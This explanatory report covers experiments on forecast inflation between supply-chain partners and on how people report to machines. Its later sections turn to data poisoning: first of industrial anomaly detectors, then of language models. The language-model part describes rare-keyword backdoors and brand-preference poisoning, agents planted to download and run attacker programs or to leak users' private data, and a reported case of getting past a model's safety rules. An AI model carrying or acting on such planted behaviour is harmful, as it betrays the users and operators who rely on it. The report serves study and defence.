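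The first part is the manufacturer's expected profit, where r is the resale price, w is the price it pays the supplier, D is demand, K is the supplier's capacity, and E is the average over possible demand. The second part is the discomfort of lying. The function φ is zero for an honest report and positive for a false one, and β measures how much the manufacturer minds lying.

Suppose the manufacturer earns 40 on each sale, the supplier adds half a unit of capacity for every unit reported, and an added unit of capacity has a 40% chance of being needed. One more unit in the report is then worth 0.5 × 0.4 × 40 = 8. If φ is the square of the exaggeration and β is 0.1, the discomfort of adding another unit reaches 8 when the exaggeration is 40, so the manufacturer stops there. With β at 0.4, it stops at 10. (The chance of needing another unit would really fall as capacity grew, which the example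 leaves out.)

The model also shows why the prediction that reports carry no information is fragile. If the supplier ignored all reports, a manufacturer would gain nothing by lying, and one who disliked lying even slightly would tell the truth. The supplier would then be wrong to ignore the reports.

### Partners in Dallas and Beijing

Trust also depends on who the partners are. Özer, Zheng and Ren ran the game with 282 undergraduates at the University of Texas at Dallas and Tsinghua University in Beijing. Some played with partners in their own laboratory and others with partners in the other country, after a video link had shown each group that the other was real. American participants earned about $30 on average plus a $10 attendance fee, and the researchers adjusted the Chinese payments for local living costs.

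Even with honest information, people tend to order too close to average demand. To separate this habit from distrust, every participant first played 15 rounds as a supplier to a computerised retailer that always told the truth, then 15 rounds with human partners. If a participant made 280 units when the computer forecast 300, but 240 when a human partner forecast 300, the 40-unit difference is the reduction due to distrust.

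The table shows how much the retailer inflated its forecast on average, followed by how much the supplier discounted it. The average private forecast was about 250 units. In the first two columns of results, partners changed every round.

| Supplier and retailer | Unit cost 80 | Unit cost 20 | Unit cost 80, same partner throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas, Dallas | 21 / 21 | 31 / 20 | 7 / 29 |
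| Dallas, Beijing | 42 / 36 | 61 / 33 | 24 / 24 |
| Beijing, Dallas | 27 / 36 | 12 / 17 | 11 / 19 |
| Beijing, Beijing | 48 / 56 | 62 / 78 | 22 / 39 |

When partners changed between rounds, retailers in Beijing inflated their forecasts about twice as much as those in Dallas, or more. Suppliers in Beijing were also much more suspicious of retailers in their own laboratory than of retailers in Dallas. In a survey afterwards, Chinese participants rated Americans as more trusting and trustworthy in general, and Özer and colleagues attribute the difference in trust mainly to that belief.

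Suppliers did not always discount forecasts by the amount retailers had inflated them. Among Beijing pairs with cheap production, suppliers subtracted 78 units from forecasts that retailers had inflated by only 62. Honest retailers suffer most from this, because an anonymous supplier discounts their reports too. In the Beijing pairs with costly production, retailers who had received less stock in earlier rounds later inflated more, and both honesty and trust declined. This resembles a spiral that could occur in a real supply chain, in which inflation and discounting reinforce each other.

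Total profit in those pairs, as a share of the most a supply chain could earn, was about 10 percentage points lower than in the Dallas pairs. Keeping the same partner raised that share by nearly 12 points in those pairs, where strangers trusted each other less, but brought no significant gain in the Dallas pairs.

Results from two campuses are weak evidence of a difference between China and the United States. Several earlier experiments, using games in which participants handed over money instead of information, found Chinese participants at least as willing to trust as Americans. It is safer to conclude that different groups inflated their forecasts by very different amounts under the same prices and rules.

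### Regional managers and a shared stock

Managers in the same firm can also harm each other by exaggerating their forecasts. Spiliotopoulou, Donohue and Gürbüz (2016), in *Information reliability in supply chains*, studied regional managers who send forecasts to a central planner. The planner orders one stock for all the regions, and the firm later divides it in proportion to actual demand. An exaggerated forecast can therefore increase the total stock but not the manager's share of it. Each region also pays for the stock it receives, so a manager who gets too much loses money.

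*Information Reliability in Supply Chains*, a doctoral thesis (Spiliotopoulou, 2013), describes an earlier version of the experiment. Thirty-seven students at the University of Minnesota played 30 rounds for between $10 and $20. Demand averaged 250 units per region. The conflict of interest was tiny, because the total stock that was best for a manager was within 1% of the total that was best for the firm.

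When two managers shared a stock and demand was uncertain, they still exaggerated their forecasts in 61% of reports and told the truth in 16%. The average exaggeration was about 14 units. The planner distrusted the reports and ordered an average of 18 units less than they implied, but this was still 14 more than the best order given the true forecasts. When the managers knew their demand exactly, honest reporting by everyone was consistent with the theory, but they exaggerated in 72% of reports, though by less than 5 units on average.

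A third set of results makes the motive for misreporting less clear. When there was only one manager, the manager and the planner had identical interests, so the manager could gain nothing by lying. The manager still misreported more than half the time, and understated demand twice as often as overstating it. Only five people played that role, but some of the misreporting in these games probably comes from caution or confusion, and a company would be wrong to treat every inaccurate forecast as manipulation.

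The 2016 experiments added two conditions that matter for automated planning. In one, both managers had the same information about local demand, so differing reports would have revealed that at least one was false. This risk of detection did not deter them from exaggerating. In the other, Spiliotopoulou, Donohue and Gürbüz automated the planner's ordering decision. Orders varied less, but profit did not improve. Automation removes the planner's erratic judgement but not the managers' reasons for exaggerating. The thesis also proved that, when a program takes uncertain forecasts at face value, at least one manager will want to change strategy whatever fixed reporting strategies the managers use.

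Even so, sharing forecasts significantly increased profit in every version. A planner that threw out inflated reports would lose the real information in them.

### When inflation helps the supplier

An inflated forecast can even benefit the supplier that receives it, if that supplier would otherwise build too little capacity. Li, Li and Zhang (2023), in *Supplier bottleneck and information dissemination*, studied a buyer who needs a different component from each of two or three suppliers. The buyer can make only as many products as the scarcest component allows. If two suppliers can deliver 200 units and the third 150, the first two each waste 50 units of capacity.

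The researchers paid 112 students at a Chinese university to play ten rounds. In theory, suppliers should have ignored the buyer's forecast and built the same capacity regardless of the number of suppliers. Instead, each extra unit in the forecast raised a supplier's capacity by 0.70 units when there were two suppliers and by 0.42 when there were three. Each supplier built about 35 units less when there were three suppliers than when there were two, and the lowest capacity in the group was about 61 units lower.

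Li and colleagues attribute this to each supplier's fear that another supplier will build less capacity. The more suppliers there are, the lower the smallest capacity is likely to be, and the riskier it is to build more than that. A higher forecast can counteract this fear by leading all the suppliers to build more at once. In the experiment, buyers reported forecasts higher than their true ones in more than 87% of cases.

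The benefit arises only if suppliers are building less than a single well-informed supplier would, and a higher report raises the lowest capacity faster than it raises the others. The factory in the earlier worked example, which believed the customer and ended up with unsold parts, meets neither condition. Li and colleagues derived the benefit from a model of their volunteers' behaviour and did not run a comparison group with honest buyers. Their experiment therefore shows that suppliers underbuild and respond to reports, but not how much inflation helps them.

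### Honesty towards machines

In these experiments, volunteers typed their forecasts into a computer, but a person usually read them. An automated planning system removes that reader. The best evidence on how this affects honesty comes from a simpler task. In *Honesty in the Digital Age*, Cohn, Gesche and Maréchal (2022) asked students in Zurich to toss a coin ten times at home and report the results, and paid them 2 Swiss francs (about $2) for each success they reported. Nobody could tell whether a particular student had lied, but honest students would report 50% successes on average.

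If students lie only to gain, the share of failures they report as successes is twice the reported success rate minus one, so a group reporting 62% successes has misreported 24% of its failures. By this measure, students cheated on about 8% of failures when they told a person over a voice call and 12% when they typed to a person in a chat. They cheated on 23% when they filled in an online form and 20% when they spoke to an automated system that played recordings of the experimenters' voices. Neither speaking instead of typing nor giving the machine a human voice made much difference.

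People seem to care what a listener thinks of them, even when the listener can do nothing. If all students were honest, 5.5% would be expected to report eight or more successes. The share was 8% among students who reported to a person and 21% among those who reported to a machine. In a second experiment, students could choose between a call and the form. For each extra success they had reported in an earlier round, they were about 4 percentage points more likely to choose the form. Cohn and colleagues suggest that firms could offer customers the same choice and audit those who avoid talking to a person.

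The finding may not hold for every machine. Two earlier experiments that Cohn and colleagues cite found no significant difference in honesty between telephone and computer, but those experiments changed both the means of communication and the human presence at the same time. The automated system in the Zurich experiment prompted students only with recorded messages, and people may behave differently towards a chatbot that can question them. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites experiments in which people cheated less in front of a robot or digital avatar than when alone, if it signalled awareness of the situation. A planning portal that immediately commented on a forecast 40% above last month's orders might have a similar effect, but a blank form probably would not.

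The coin experiment is a reason to expect customers to inflate forecasts more when they enter them in a form than when they give them to a planner by telephone. It doesn't show how much more, because a coin toss leaves no record, while a forecast can be compared with later orders. The regional managers' experiment also removed the human planner, and profit neither rose nor collapsed. A cautious company could let software do the calculations and have a person ask about unusual forecasts.

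### Students, small stakes and known rules

A student who exaggerated in these games might gain a few dollars, while a purchasing manager who runs out of parts could lose a bonus or a job. Higher stakes make lying more profitable but also make a supplier's retaliation more damaging, so they could either increase or reduce exaggeration.

Experience may matter too. Among the Dallas and Beijing students, majoring in business or economics made no difference. Work experience appeared to make retailers more honest and suppliers less trusting, and when production was cheap, suppliers who knew game theory trusted less. A sales team that has negotiated forecasts for years could therefore be more honest than students but less trusting.

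The rules also gave suppliers more certainty than they usually have, because everyone knew the prices, the costs and the range of possible demand. In the game with partners in Dallas and Beijing, a retailer could not report more than 400 units, so one with a private forecast of 380 could add at most 20. Real customers face no such ceiling, and their suppliers may not know what a shortage would cost the customer. But a real supplier can often compare years of a customer's forecasts with its orders, which volunteers could not do because they had a new partner every round.

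## Experiments on industrial models trained on corrupted data

Besides forecasts, factories rely on sensor readings and inspection images. Many experiments that corrupt these data involve *anomaly detectors*, models that learn what normal data look like and raise an alert when new data differ. Such detectors suit factories and waterworks, which have many records of normal operation but few of any particular fault or attack.

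### How a detector learns what is normal

One common type is the *autoencoder*, a neural network that compresses a set of sensor readings into fewer numbers and then approximates the original readings from them. Engineers train it on records of normal operation. It learns, for example, that a tank's level rises while the inflow valve is open, and it rebuilds readings that fit this pattern accurately. If the level sensor reports a falling level while water is pouring in, the rebuilt reading will be far from the reported one. The system raises an alert when the gap exceeds a limit, usually for several readings in a row so that brief spikes do not trigger it.

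Other detectors store training records and measure how far a new record is from the closest ones. They have no examples of known faults, so they treat every stored record as normal. Suppose a healthy pump vibrates at 2 to 4 units, and the detector raises an alert if the nearest training record is more than 1 unit away. It will accept anything from 1 to 5. Now suppose the training data include a few records at 8 units, from a day when a bearing was failing and nobody marked the records as abnormal. The detector will also accept anything from 7 to 9, and may miss the next failing bearing.

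### A worked example: gradual drift

Plants often retrain their detectors because equipment ages and materials change. Suppose a system uses the average of the last accepted batch as its baseline and raises an alert when a new batch's average differs from that baseline by more than 3 units. The baseline starts at 100, and a supplier's reports rise by 2 units before each retraining.

| Round | Baseline before | Report | Difference | Alert | Baseline after |
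|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 102 | 2 | No | 102 |
| 2 | 102 | 104 | 2 | No | 104 |
| 3 | 104 | 106 | 2 | No | 106 |
| 4 | 106 | 108 | 2 | No | 108 |
| 5 | 108 | 110 | 2 | No | 110 |

After five rounds the baseline has moved 10 units without an alert. A single jump from 100 to 110 would have set one off.

Mixing old data with new slows this down. If the baseline moves only 30% of the way towards each accepted report, as in the example of the inflated forecast, the first report moves it to 100.6. The second report, 104, is then 3.4 units above the baseline and triggers an alert. The supplier can still succeed by raising its reports more slowly, but the baseline can now move at most 0.9 units per round, so a shift of 10 units takes at least 12 rounds, compared with four if the system uses only the latest batch.

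### Detectors retrained on live data

The first experiments on this weakness in neural-network detectors were published between 2020 and 2022. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, used records from Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a scaled-down treatment plant at a university in Singapore. The records cover seven days of normal operation and four days with 36 staged attacks. In a typical attack, a false level reading makes the controller keep filling a tank that is already full.

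The imagined intruder could falsify a sensor's readings and knew everything about the detector. The plant retrained the detector only on data that had not triggered an alert, so the intruder had to approach the final false reading in small steps, as in the drift example. The intruder also had to make sure the detector kept accepting ordinary data, because a run of false alarms would have exposed the manipulation.

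Kravchik and Shabtai could not hide any of ten full-strength attacks by poisoning the training data. When they weakened the attacks, four went undetected, though one of these needed no poisoning. Adding two related sensors to the model blocked three of the four, and halving the alert limit blocked the other. They concluded that such detectors "cannot easily be manipulated".

A second paper on the same plant, *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021), reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It tested seven attacks against detectors that examined shorter or longer stretches of data, and used two methods to calculate the false data. The simpler method succeeded in 25 of 28 combinations and the more elaborate one in 20.

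The second paper does not explain the change, but it tested milder attacks. In the original recordings, most attacks set a sensor far outside its normal range. One tank level reached 1.8 on a scale where the highest normal value was 1, and two attacks on a flow sensor went out of range by more than 20 times the range's width. The 2021 experiments left out the flow sensor and re-created the remaining attacks by altering normal records, because nobody knew the true water levels during the original attacks. In the re-created attacks, the false readings differed from the true ones by no more than the width of the normal range.

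Tests on artificial signals support this explanation. In the 2021 experiments, poisoning could make the detector accept a false reading with an error of up to 90% of the normal range, provided the reading stayed inside that range. For readings outside the range, the error could reach only 50%, partly because the network's design capped its output. The two conclusions are therefore probably compatible. Slow poisoning can make a detector accept an ordinary reading at the wrong time, such as a low level when the tank is full, but it is much less effective at making a reading outside the normal range look normal.

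Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, turned to the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant, because a running plant, unlike recorded data, reacts to false readings. Its twenty controllers adjust the process in response to sensor readings, so each false reading disturbed other sensors too and could shut the plant down too early. The researchers had to train two extra models, one to predict how the plant would respond and the other to predict shutdowns.

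With this help they successfully poisoned the detector in all four attacks they had designed, using 4 to 11 false sequences. Without poisoning, the detector raised 73 to 349 alerts per attack. With poisoning, it raised none in three attacks and 71 in the fourth, but those came only just before the shutdown, too late to be useful.

An attack's success depended heavily on knowledge of the detector. False data prepared for an autoencoder failed in all 70 tests against another type of network, though they did bring that network closer to accepting the attack. Most attacks also required long sequences of false data, often longer than the original training data. Running two detectors side by side, one examining short stretches of data and the other long ones, made poisoning harder. In one test, it took 8 false sequences to poison the first detector alone, 5 to poison the second alone, and 62 to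 poison both together.

### Abnormal records in the archive

Many plants train detectors on archived records instead of live data. These records may include periods of abnormal operation that someone failed to mark or chose not to mark. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) compared how 11 detectors perform when trained on such records, again using data from SWaT.

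The researchers corrupted the normal training data by adding randomly chosen attack records, adding the attack records that most resembled the average normal record, or adding small random errors to some of the normal records. The *poisoning rate*, the number of manipulated records as a share of the original number of training records, was 1%, 3%, 5% or 10%. They used clean data to set each detector's alert limit and to test the detector.

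The table gives each detector's F1 score, which combines the share of alerts that were correct with the share of attacks caught. A perfect detector scores 1. The last column shows the largest loss under any type and amount of contamination.

| Detector | How it judges a new record | F1, clean training data | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence autoencoder | Rebuilds 30 records in a row | 0.881 | 0.442 |
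| Local outlier factor | Compares density with that around its 20 nearest records | 0.876 | 0.660 |
| Angle-based | Compares angles to the 10 nearest records | 0.874 | 0.674 |
| Autoencoder | Rebuilds one record | 0.867 | 0.302 |
| Nearest neighbours | Measures distance to the fifth-nearest record | 0.848 | 0.648 |
| Support vector machine | Draws one boundary around normal data | 0.814 | 0.068 |
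| Principal components | Checks the fit with the main patterns in all the data | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| Histograms | Checks how common each sensor's value is | 0.771 | 0.007 |
| Clusters | Measures distance to large groups of records | 0.754 | 0.182 |
| Isolation forest | Counts the random splits needed to isolate it | 0.733 | 0.000 |
| Robust covariance | Measures distance from a trimmed centre | 0.726 | 0.126 |

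Randomly chosen attack records did the most damage. At a corruption rate of only 1%, the nearest-neighbour detector's score fell from 0.85 to 0.34, the angle-based detector's from 0.87 to 0.31 and the local outlier factor's from 0.88 to 0.40. At their worst, these three detectors missed more than 70% of attack records, compared with 14% to 23% after clean training. The score of the sequence autoencoder, the best detector on clean data, fell to 0.44. The ordinary autoencoder's score declined more gradually, to 0.57 at a corruption rate of 10%.

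The detectors that failed worst compare each record with only a few neighbours. If a detector measures the distance to the fifth-nearest training record, five similar attack records can make that attack look normal, even among thousands of good records. The most stable detectors draw on many more records. Principal components describe the main ways in which all the sensors vary together, and they hardly change when 1% of the records are bad. Each of the isolation forest's 100 trees uses 256 random records, of which only two or three would be bad at that rate.

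The isolation forest performed no worse when trained on contaminated data, but it missed 42% of attack records even after clean training. The support vector machine and principal components missed about 30%, and Ozbek and colleagues judged them the best compromise between accuracy, stability and the amount of computing required.

The experiment may exaggerate the weakness of the neighbour-based detectors. The researchers split the records randomly between training and testing, and records taken a second apart are often nearly identical. An attack record added to the training data could therefore closely match one in the test data. In a working plant, a new fault might be much less similar to an earlier one in the training data.

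The stable detectors may also be less safe than they look, because nobody designed the added records to fool a particular model. Ozbek and colleagues cite 2009 work in which data designed to fool detectors based on principal components distorted them. The small random errors had little effect on any detector, but the experiment did not include a lasting error in one direction, such as a sensor that always reads slightly low.

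### Defective parts among the good ones

Visual inspection systems can fail in the same way. Some store features of small patches from images of sound parts, then compare each patch of a new image with the most similar stored patch. If a scratched part is mistakenly included among the sound ones, the system stores the scratch too, and similar scratches no longer stand out. Safarov, Park and colleagues (2026) note in *Memory-Distilled Selection for Noise-Robust Anomaly Detection* that even rigorous manual screening misses some defective parts.

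The researchers tested a training method meant to withstand defective images in the training data. It builds 100 small memories, each from a random tenth of the stored features. A rare scratch is missing from most of the memories, while ordinary surfaces appear in all of them, so the scratch still looks unusual on average. The method then trains a network mainly on the images that look most normal. The researchers added defective images to three public collections, making up as much as 40% of the training images in one of them, MVTec AD. The same defective images appeared in the test, so a model that had memorised them would have failed.

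At 40%, the method gave a defective image a higher anomaly score than a sound one in 99.16% of pairs. This measures how well the method ranks images, but the number of defects a factory would miss also depends on where it sets the alert limit. The added images covered many kinds of defect, which helps a method that relies on each defect being rare. A supplier who wanted a buyer's system to accept one recurring flaw could send many examples of it, which might make the method less effective.

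Other inspection models learn from labels such as "sound" and "cracked", which careless or dishonest labelling can corrupt. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), changing 5% of the labels on images of handwritten digits lowered a simple linear model's accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, and changing 10% lowered it by 4.2 points. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, lost only 0.6 points at 5%. The result suggests that scattered labelling errors do limited damage to overall accuracy, although the test used digits rather than castings.

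Targeted changes are more useful to someone with an interest in the result. In *PoiCGAN*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) simulated 20 participants who trained a shared model without exchanging their images. From round 50 of 200, the eight malicious participants trained only on artificial images that looked like one class but were labelled as another. The researchers used images of steel surfaces, power-line equipment and material textures.

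On average, the shared model mislabelled 84% of test images from the targeted class, while its overall accuracy fell from 94% to 85%. Three defences against malicious participants lowered this share only to 67% on average. A check of overall accuracy would show some decline, but would not reveal that the model mislabelled most images from one class.

The model confused one kind of defect with another. The experiment did not measure missed defects, because the steel and power-line collections have no class for sound parts. Confusing two defects could still be worth money if, for example, a mill pays for flaws from rolling and a haulier pays for scratches.

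A planted trigger could let defects through more directly. *BadSAD* (2024) describes a backdoor in a type of image anomaly detector with uses in industrial inspection. The poisoned detector classifies images containing the trigger as normal but still flags other abnormal images. An ordinary accuracy test could easily miss the backdoor because it would not include the trigger.

Predictive maintenance models estimate how long a machine will last before it fails. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) tested altered sensor readings on benchmark data for jet engines. Because the study manipulated inputs rather than the training data, its results do not show what would happen if technicians trained such a model on falsified repair logs.

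All of these experiments used a small test plant, simulations or public image collections rather than working factories. None measured how many more defective parts left a real production line because somebody had corrupted the training data.

### People with ordinary access

Most of these experiments assume a hostile intruder or malicious participant, or add bad records without specifying who would benefit. A technician, sensor vendor or supplier has different access from these attackers and usually a different aim.

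The experiment by Ozbek and colleagues most closely matches the technician's situation. A technician who wants to avoid blame for a bad shift can leave it unmarked in the archive without knowing anything about the detector. The experiment's training data contained about 277,000 normal records, or 77 hours at one record per second, so a corruption rate of 1% corresponds to about 46 minutes of abnormal operation. However, the added records came from many different attacks. A single unmarked incident would probably hide only similar faults, which may be enough for the technician.

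A sensor vendor can already replace a sensor or change its calibration, which is the access Kravchik and Shabtai imagined for their intruder. Kravchik and colleagues add that related sensors commonly share a supply chain, so comparing one with another may not expose the tampering. But a vendor rarely knows which model the plant uses or when the plant retrains it, and the 70 failed tests against another network suggest that carefully calculated poisoning would often fail without that knowledge. Small, steady changes, as in the drift example, may be enough for a vendor who only wants ageing sensors to pass as healthy, provided that the plant keeps updating its baseline.

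A supplier avoids the main difficulty of the chemical-plant simulation, because no controller opens or closes valves in response to the measurements sent with a batch of steel. The supplier also learns roughly where the limit lies from the batches the buyer accepts and rejects. But the buyer can measure the steel again, which is impossible with a past water level.

The results of Liu and colleagues apply less well to a single supplier. In their main experiment, 40% of the participants worked together, and the attack's success rate rose with the share of malicious participants. One dishonest company among twenty would have much less influence, unless it could amplify its contribution to the shared model.

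Electricity customers come closer to having both access to the training data and a motive to corrupt it. *Data Poisoning* (2024), a survey of threats to power grids, cites a study in which poisoned meter data misled detectors of electricity theft. A household that steals power also supplies some of the records that such a detector learns from. It gains a little each month for as long as its false consumption data looks normal, whereas the intruder in the water plant has to hide one dramatic event.

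## Experiments on language models trained on poisoned text

A language model has a much wider reach than a defect detector, which a factory usually trains for its own use. One developer trains the language model on text by millions of strangers, and many companies then build on it. A seller or supplier who could influence that training would change the answers that those companies' customers receive.

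Outsiders' text enters a language model's training at three stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next *token* (a word or piece of a word) in a huge amount of text, mostly from the web, so anyone who can publish a page may contribute. In *fine-tuning*, a developer or business customer trains the model further on far fewer examples, which often come from contractors, vendors or public collections. Many developers then adjust the model using feedback, such as records of which of two answers people preferred.

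In nearly all the work described here, researchers planted the poisoned text themselves and assumed that somebody would have a reason to do so.

### The 250-document experiment

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch to find out how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute ran the study together.

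The poisoned documents were meant to train a harmless behaviour, in which the model produced gibberish whenever a rare keyword appeared in its input. Each document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the keyword, then several hundred random tokens. Anthropic explains in its summary that gibberish is easy to measure straight after pretraining, whereas behaviour such as writing insecure code shows up reliably only after further training.

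The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Larger models normally train on more text, so the researchers used about 20 tokens per parameter, which gave the largest model more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in the training data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, and repeated every combination three times because training involves chance.

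The effect was measured as the increase in the *perplexity* of the model's output, meaning how unpredictable the text is, when the keyword was present. At an increase of 50, the text was visibly damaged. With 100 poisoned documents, the backdoor failed at every model size. With 250, the increase exceeded 200 at every size, though the smallest model ended with roughly half the increase of the two largest. With 500, the results for the different sizes nearly overlapped.

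### Why the count matters more than the share

Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. The poisoned documents in this study averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The table compares that total with the amount a 0.1% share would require.

| Model size (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
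|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training text, adding more text does not protect a model by diluting them, and it gives outsiders more places to publish them.

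Smaller experiments had similar results. Souly and colleagues taught a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The number of poisoned examples also mattered most when they fine-tuned a finished chatbot to obey harmful requests after a trigger, even as they raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

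A likely reason is that the clean text contains nothing about the trigger, so training on it does little to weaken the association. Larger models also learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution.

The poisoned share of the training text matters when the harm is a general loss of quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on text with different poisoned shares and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. This decline followed a power law, C × ε^a, where ε is the poisoned share and C and a are constants fitted to the results.

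Simple theory predicts that the exponent a is 2. Poison moves the parameters by a distance proportional to ε, and a well-trained model is near a minimum of the loss, where the increase in loss is proportional to the square of that distance. Halving the poisoned share should therefore cut the increase to a quarter. Halder and colleagues measured exponents that were not whole numbers and that changed with model size and training time. They suggest this is because much of what a model learns comes from rare, extreme examples. A training process that limits the influence of extreme examples keeps out some poison but also loses some of that information. Adding clean text reduces this kind of damage whatever the exact exponent.

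A seller normally wants to make a model give a particular answer rather than make it worse, so the count is probably the better guide to what a seller could achieve. But the clean text contains nothing to counteract poisoned text about a rare keyword, whereas a claim that one car maker is better than another competes with everything else people have written about both.

Getting the documents into the training data may be harder than writing them. Anthropic considers access the attacker's main limit, and points out that an attacker who could guarantee that one web page would be included could simply make the page longer. Graf and colleagues estimate that an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, but they assume that each web comment has the same effect as one poisoned document. Their simulated comments averaged under 40 words, or perhaps 50 tokens. If the total amount of text matters,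 matching 420,000 tokens would take about 8,400 comments and more than 6 million attempts.

### Planting a preference for a brand

To plant brand preferences, Graf and colleagues wrote 60 short questions for each of three pairs of companies (Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, Pfizer and Moderna), with answers that favoured the first company for reasons such as safety, cost or comfort. They put 40 questions from each set into the training text and kept 20 for testing. The test compared the probability the model gave each favourable answer with the names as written and with the names swapped. The preference didn't depend on a trigger, so it could affect any user who asked about the companies.

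The largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the chosen company in 52.5% of cases when trained without poison. That rose to 63.7% when poison made up 0.001% of the training text, and to 71.5% at 0.1%.

The results also fit the idea that the number of poisoned tokens matters more than their share of the training data. The models trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so a model with 65 million parameters and a poisoned share of 0.01% trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens. Its preference shifted by 9.5 percentage points. A model with 709 million parameters and a poisoned share of 0.001% trained on about 284,000 poisoned tokens, and its preference shifted by 11.1 points. Some other model sizes match less closely.

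Clean instruction training weakened the preference most in the larger models. After this training, the 1.3-billion-parameter model favoured the chosen company by only 2 or 3 points more than a clean model did, which could be chance with 20 test questions per pair of companies. A little-known brand might be easier to promote than Citroën because there is less honest text to compete with. Graf and colleagues make a similar point about languages with little text online.

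Sales claims may survive better than gibberish when developers prepare training data. Some developers use a model to rewrite web pages before training on them. When Graf and colleagues tried this, the rewriting removed gibberish triggers but kept about two-thirds of the sales claims.

### Whether later training removes the behaviour

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoor would survive the training that turns a pretrained model into a product. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, which shares two of their co-authors, covers the whole process. The researchers pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, then used clean data to train them as agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The planted behaviour was to download and run a program chosen by the attacker.

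One trigger was a rare string that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was an ordinary file location containing a particular company's name, which would appear naturally on that company's computers. The researchers gave each agent 32 attempts at every task and counted the task as a success if the agent ran the program at least once. With the company name as the trigger, the finished agents ran it in 13% of tasks at the smallest size, 52% at the middle size and 93% at the largest. With the rare string, the largest agent ran it in about 10%. Agents almost never ran the program without a trigger, and they scored as well as clean models on tests of ability.

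A poisoned share of 0.1% of 100 billion tokens is 100 million tokens, nearly 240 times as much as the 250 documents contained. The researchers also tried a share of 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount in the 250 documents. At that share, the largest agent still ran the program occasionally. An amount of text similar to 250 documents may therefore still affect a finished agent, but reaching the 93% rate took far more.

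Later training can remove some planted behaviour. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned chatbots to answer harmful questions when the user added a particular ordinary sentence. With 2% of the examples that taught refusal poisoned, about 90 examples, the added sentence worked more than 90% of the time. Preference training on clean data then reduced that rate to almost zero.

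The difference may depend on what the later training rewards. Preference training for safety directly discourages harmful answers, whereas training an agent to use a computer may never involve the planted rule. That would explain both results, but not why brand preferences faded most in the larger models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme, describes removing planted behaviour completely without damaging normal performance as an unsolved problem. It also reports that models can pick up similar weaknesses by accident, so odd behaviour alone does not prove that anyone planted it.

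*AI Integrity* describes a case outside the laboratory. In 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. According to the report, users could then get around the model's safety rules. The report relies on an account that the researcher co-wrote. The case involved no seller or supplier.

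### Poisoned examples for fine-tuning

Fine-tuning sets are small enough for one contributor to supply a noticeable part. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) mixed 10 poisoned examples with 1,000 clean ones and fine-tuned 12 models on them. The poisoned examples taught the models to include a chosen year, animal, place or personal name in one kind of writing, such as poems. A request for that kind of writing set off the behaviour without a separate trigger.

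Across all settings, the planted item appeared in an average of 38.8% of the poems, and for 11 of the 12 models the rate exceeded 70% in the setting that worked best on that model. The item appeared in fewer than 0.5% of answers to unrelated tasks. Mentioning it five times instead of once in each poisoned example roughly doubled the effect, but longer outputs weakened it. Sun and colleagues found no consistent relationship between the effect and model size, from 2 billion to 32 billion parameters. The planted item was not a brand, but the behaviour resembles product placement, and a vendor of training examples could try the same thing for a paying client.

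Companies also fine-tune agents on records of past tasks, each showing what the agent saw and what it did next. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes poisoning such records to make an agent send a user's private information to an outside server after a trigger. One agent, which handled customer service for a simulated shop, was fine-tuned on about 4,000 records. It never leaked information with 40 poisoned records, but leaked it in 1% of tasks with 80 and in 97% with 100, or 2.5% of the records.

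A second agent, which learned to use websites from 45,000 records, needed at least 225 poisoned records to show any effect. With 454, the attack succeeded 99% of the time. The number required can therefore vary with the task even if it varies little with the amount of clean data.

The poisoned agents completed about as many tasks as clean ones, so ordinary performance checks would not have revealed the problem. Further fine-tuning on thousands of clean records left the shop agent's leak rate above 90%. Boisvert and colleagues also let a poisoned agent practise on new tasks and rewarded it for completing them. Its success rate rose from 35% to 45%, but the leak rate stayed near 100%, since an agent can leak data and still finish the task. Screening tools missed most of the poisoned records in most tests.

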